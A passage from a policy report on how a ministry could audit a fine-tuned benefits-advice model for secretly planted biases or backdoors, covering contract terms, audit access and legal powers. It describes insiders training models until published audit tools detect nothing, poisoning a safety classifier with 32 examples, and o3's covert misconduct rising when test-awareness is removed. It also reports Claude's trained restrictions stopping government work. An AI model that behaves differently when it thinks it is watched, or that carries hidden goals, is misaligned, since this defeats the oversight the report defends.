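The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from. It doesn't strictly require an earlier version, because the auditor can compare several behaviours in the same model. For the benefits model, she could train one copy to recommend the engineer's claims firm and other copies to recommend its rivals, and see which copy learned its recommendation first. A difference in speed might have an innocent cause, such as one firm's heavy advertising in the pre-training text. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

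### Backdoors that no test can find

Some theoretical results suggest that searching the finished model could be hopeless. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that, if standard cryptography is sound, a trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect by querying the model or, in certain networks with one hidden layer, even by reading the weights. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) conclude that even unlimited computing power would barely help anyone tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. They assume that inputs are whole numbers, that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses them, and that later layers never stretch or shrink differences too much.

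Language models made by ordinary training don't fit these assumptions well. Their inputs are whole numbers, because each token has a number, but their first layer is a table of values that training adjusts, not a fixed random matrix, and nothing in ordinary training keeps the later layers within the required limits. The backdoor also works by letting its owner change an input drastically while barely changing the output. That could help someone get a forged image past a detector, but it wouldn't make a benefits model favour a political party. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a separate result that covers some language models, but it relies on a heavy form of program scrambling that is far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs.

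Adding conversations to a fine-tuning dataset is ordinary training, which the experiments above suggest often leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. They add that this may make test models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely. The theorems rule out a test guaranteed to work on every possible network, but they don't prove that a secret loyalty would be undetectable.

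In the 2026 result, the dishonest trainer uses the same data and updates as an honest one and cheats only in drawing the random numbers for the first layer. A replay of the training records that accepted the trainer's starting weights would therefore reveal nothing wrong, which is another reason for the ministry to fix the random seed.

### An insider who knows the audit

The engineer with shares in a claims firm is the least able to hide a bias from the audit, because the ministry can list the claims firms, compare the model with its published original, and swap firms' names in its questions. She also can't easily run the whole audit herself and retrain the model until it passes. But her 164 conversations would be only 0.4% of the dataset, whereas half of the conversations used to train the AuditBench models demonstrated the hidden behaviour. A bias trained on so small a share of the data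 may be weak, or it may leave too little trace for these tools to find. The experiments so far don't cover that case.

Petri, the AuditBench agent and the introspection adapters have all been published, so the pipeline team could rehearse by running them on its own model and training until the tools detected nothing. AuditBench's concealment training is a mild version of this, since it taught models to withstand questioning but not white-box tools. The UK experiment came closer, because the team preparing the models set out to defeat the auditors and succeeded. As with the tests of the ten clauses, the ministry's auditor should choose her methods after delivery, keep at least one private, and download the original model from its publisher. If she finds a problem, she should not tell the team exactly which test exposed it, because they may train the model to pass that test and leave the bias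 in place.

She also can't rely on the team's own monitoring software. Forethought's research agenda warns that someone with access to the training pipeline could tamper with the model that screens the data. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, and robustness fell so little that testers could miss the backdoor.

Leadership can do all this and also have the loyalty built into the company's own base model. The comparison methods would then have no clean original for comparison, and introspection adapters would be much less effective. The auditor would have to rely on questioning the model and reading its internal activity. In Anthropic's test, an agent that could read that activity as text still missed the hidden motive in at least 85% of its attempts.

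## Audit access, independence and legal powers

Each of the four claims in the developer's letter needs different evidence. Before training starts, the ministry has to settle what its auditor may see and what happens if the developer refuses to show it.

### What the auditor has to see

| Claim | What the auditor needs | What she does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Briefs, training data, rejected conversations, grading instructions and code | Reads them against the ten clauses |
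| Run | The signed training record, checkpoints and job logs, with machines for replay or attestation reports | Checks that the declared training, and nothing else, produced the weights |
| Weights | The delivered weights, and attestation reports from the servers that answer citizens | Compares the digests and checks the system prompt |
| Goals | Queries, the model's written reasoning, its weights and internal activity, and permission to retrain copies | Tests the clauses and looks for goals nobody ordered |

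Staff interviews help with all four. A log can show that an engineer uploaded a batch of conversations, but staff have to explain why. If two members of the data team, interviewed separately, disagree about who chose the model that wrote the conversations, the auditor knows to check the records of that choice next.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines grey-box access as a middle level between black-box and white-box access, in which the auditor gets a limited view inside the model, such as the scores it gives to each possible next word. Its definition of white-box access includes the training data and development documents, while other researchers use the term for weights and internal activity alone. A contract that promised "white-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute over whether the data was included,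 so the ministry should list the files it wants.

### Why developers hold back, and how to show secrets safely

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary, protecting training data and weights, and requiring assessors to prove that they can protect confidential information before they receive it. It also observes that few organisations can do this work well.

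Giving an auditor access to a model's data and weights carries risks. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and an auditor who works for several developers may carry ideas from one to another. But the ministry's auditor can't check the recipe claim without the data, and she can do little to check the goals claim without the weights.

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They list seven risks of outside access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the audit ends. They map these risks to six types of access and assign safeguards to the developer, the auditor or both. The safeguards follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access a task requires, for a limited time.

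One of the seven risks the report lists is that someone tampers with the model. An auditor with permission to change the benefits model would in effect be a fourth insider, so she should retrain only copies. The ministry should check the digest of the public version afterwards. The report had Google's support and leaves out government regulators and open models. It is mostly about protecting an honest developer's secrets, so it is less useful to an authority that suspects the developer.

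*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an isolated environment where the auditor can't remove the weights and the developer can't watch her tests and train the model to pass them. The idea comes from the clean rooms used in company mergers, where a separate team examines confidential files and reports only its conclusions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for such evaluations on protected Nvidia chips, though only with small systems that weren't in public use. The ministry's model would fit on a single rented machine, which would make this kind of evaluation easier.

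Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise them. In one experiment, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert misconduct rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in another set of cases, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who could only send questions and read answers couldn't have run this experiment. With the right access, the ministry's auditor could run the same experiment with questions about claims firms.

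Apollo asks for access to a model's unedited reasoning and internal activity, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also proposes giving outside evaluators the same access the developer's own evaluators had, unless the developer can show that those outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo's business is this kind of testing, so it stands to benefit from these proposals, but the o3 result supports its case. Even auditors with deeper access, however, often missed hidden goals in the blind audits.

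### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels concern a company's safety and security as a whole. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor might conclude | What she could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of queries, with some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
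| 2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, samples of logs and interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years, with white-box access, constant monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
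| 4, very high | Constant verification by several teams, with hardware attestation and surprise inspections | The company kept to an agreed limit, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new tricks, or hardware compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

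At level 1 the auditor takes most of what the company tells her at face value, so she would catch the engineer with shares in a claims firm only if the bias showed up in her tests. At level 2 she might find the planted conversations in a sample of the data, but she still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. That assumption fails if the pipeline team chooses the sample.

Only levels 3 and 4 address deliberate deception. Level 3 would expose most concealment by the pipeline team, unless the team also maintained the monitoring. Level 4 would be needed if leadership could order several departments to cooperate to hide something. Even at level 4, no workable "agreed size" would be low enough to reveal a secret fine-tuning of the benefits model.

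Much of the expense at the top levels comes from watching every project, data centre and decision, but the ministry doesn't need a verdict on the whole company. It could apply level 4 methods, such as attestation and separate audit teams, to one small fine-tuning job. This would cost much less but leave out the developer's pre-trained model, where executives would have the best chance of hiding something.

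### What the law lets authorities demand

The EU has the broadest powers over general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

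Chan explains that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires developers to submit their model specifications to the Commission's AI Office, but the chapter covers only the most capable models and binds only companies that sign it. Developers may also have to document how well a model follows its specification, but only for behaviour connected with listed systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. The list doesn't include failure to obey the law, so it probably doesn't cover a model that recommends one claims firm too often either.

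The ministry can't use the Commission's powers itself. If it built the model into its own service, it could complain to the AI Office as a downstream provider under the Act, but it would have to allege a breach of the Act, not just of clause 6.

In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December. According to Chan, agencies can ask vendors about anything they did that would affect the accuracy of a model's answers, but neither document covers anything beyond truthfulness and neutrality. The order lets vendors explain ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specification or test results, and it directs the budget office to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Agencies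 therefore get documents, most of which they can't check. The order's one useful idea for the ministry is that the vendor pays to remove the model if an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these rules.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a third approach, which appears in a bipartisan federal discussion draft. The government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether AI systems met them. Developers would volunteer for the checks in return for a trusted label and more legal certainty. Fathom, a non-profit, has spent two years developing the approach and advocates for it. A discussion draft has no legal force, and a voluntary scheme would do little about a developer with something to hide.

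For most of what it needs to see, then, the ministry will have to rely on its contract.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a buyer suspects a developer and has no agreed way to test the suspicion. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

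On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon argued in a memo that using Claude would mean operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. In court, the government also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgments, regardless of the contract.

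Anthropic replied that it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and couldn't change a model or shut it down after delivery. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Anthropic said it had kept the two restrictions because Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and because existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and had identified no reason to believe that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations. The court noted that the government had not explained in its record why the Pentagon's own testing would miss hidden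 biases.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The California order makes similar incidents sound less serious. In one, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

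The two cases also involve different statutes. The one in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person". A domestic supplier with no hostile intent fits the second description much more easily.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the government almost unlimited power over contractors without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the buyer, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full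 court will probably take it.

Neither ruling establishes whether Claude contains anything hidden. Anthropic's point that a model can't change after delivery answers the worry about the weights, but the government's later argument was about what happens before delivery. The Pentagon's tests compare the model's answers with those of other models and people, so they can't show what happened before delivery. The Pentagon would need evidence from the training, and the same evidence from every other supplier, because it says their models are black boxes too.

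The restrictions that caused the dispute weren't secret. A developer that trains its models on its own constitution will apply those rules to the ministry's project too, and some may conflict with the ten clauses. The ministry should ask for a complete list of the rules before it signs.

### Whom to believe

The ministry could appoint and pay the auditor itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may go easy on a company that could rehire her. Some professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees, but with so few frontier developers, AI auditors may struggle to stay below that. Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company and to wait before moving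 between auditing and industry.

If the ministry appoints the auditor, the developer loses its direct hold over the auditor, but the ministry gains one. A minister who has promised to launch the service in June may not want to hear in May that the model needs retraining. Paying the auditor a fixed fee, regardless of the findings, would help.

A second team could work separately from the first. Level 4 calls for several teams with nothing important in common. If each team has a 50% chance of finding a planted bias, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two independent teams will find it, but the chance stays near 50% if both rely on the same published tools and miss the same things.

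Rival audit teams may disagree, and a civil servant can't tell which is more skilled. She can, however, ask for evidence that a third party could reproduce, such as a conversation that triggers the bias or two cryptographic digests that should match but don't. A team that has found a real problem can usually supply such evidence. One reproducible finding should therefore outweigh another team's clean report, which can only describe where that team looked. Teams rewarded for finding problems may exaggerate small ones, so the ministry would need someone to judge how serious each problem is.

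If a company board orders the model, the auditors should brief the directors before management sees the report, because executives may be responsible for any problems it describes. Brundage and colleagues would give boards the unredacted report. But the chief executive may have chosen some of the directors, and most directors learn about the company from its managers. The ministry has a similar problem, because the minister benefits if the model favours the governing party. The report should therefore also go to someone the minister can't dismiss, such as the head of the national audit office.

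Buying models from several developers lets an authority compare them and switch suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of secretly favouring the same claims firm. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least two models favour it is only about 0.7%, and the ministry could investigate whenever one model's answers differed from those of the other two. If all three developers started from the same pre-trained model and the bias came from there, the chance would be 5% again, and the models' answers would not differ in a way that revealed it. Models trained on one another's answers could also share a bias. Three models also cost more to buy and audit than one.

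For a service that advises millions of people, the best arrangement is probably a lead auditor with full access and a smaller second team that chooses its own methods. A model from another developer would be worth having for comparison, even if the service never used it to answer citizens' questions.

### Terms to agree before training starts

The ministry's lawyers would have to adapt these terms, but they cover what the auditor needs.

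1. **Specification.** The ten clauses take priority over the developer's own rules. The developer lists every other goal or restriction it trains into the model, and the ministry approves each brief that interprets a clause.
2. **Starting model.** The developer names the pre-trained model and gives the auditor its weights and training history. The ministry chooses the random seed for any further training.
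3. **Data and graders.** Before training, the developer gives the auditor all the training data, the conversations it rejected, the instructions that produced them, and the grader's weights and instructions. It trains on nothing else. During reinforcement learning, it saves every answer and score.
4. **Machines.** The developer trains the model on attested machines that the ministry rents from a company with no stake in the result. It performs only the operations on an agreed list.
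5. **Records.** The machines send logs and digests straight to the auditor. The developer explains every restart and abandoned run, and keeps the data, checkpoints and records for ten years. All signatures use post-quantum standards, and the ministry can require a replacement if one of them fails.
6. **Testing.** The developer delivers the weights to the ministry's servers. The auditor may query the model, inspect it and retrain copies. She keeps her tests private, and if the model fails, she describes the fault without revealing the test that found it.
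7. **Staff.** The auditor may interview anyone who worked on the model without a manager present. The developer releases staff from confidentiality when they speak to her and doesn't punish them for it.
8. **Independence.** The ministry appoints both audit teams and pays each a fixed fee. Lead auditors own no shares in the developer, disclose their ties to it, and do no other work for it during the contract or for two years afterwards.
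9. **Refusal.** If the developer withholds something without good reason, the auditor assumes that it would have counted against the developer. An independent expert settles disputes about access within ten working days.
10. **Changes.** The auditor's approval lapses if anyone changes the weights or the system prompt, and returns only when she has checked the new version.
11. **Payment.** The ministry holds back 30% of the price until the audit ends. If the auditor finds undeclared training, the ministry may reject the model, and the developer pays to remove and replace it.
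12. **Reporting.** The auditor sends her full report to the ministry and the national audit office on the same day, and publishes a summary.

The ninth term follows a practice Brundage and colleagues take from financial auditing, where a company can't get a clean report by refusing to open its books. This term matters most if the auditor can't get the training history covered by the second term. The tenth adapts their proposal that an audit's conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change. South Korea's science ministry had to rely heavily on what the competitors chose to disclose, and the second and sixth terms would spare the benefits ministry that difficulty.

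Developers will probably object most to the second term, because the history of a pre-trained model contains some of their most valuable secrets. They could let the auditor read it on their premises, under a confidentiality agreement. If they still refuse, the ministry can require a starting model with public data and training records, and accept that the model's answers may be somewhat worse.
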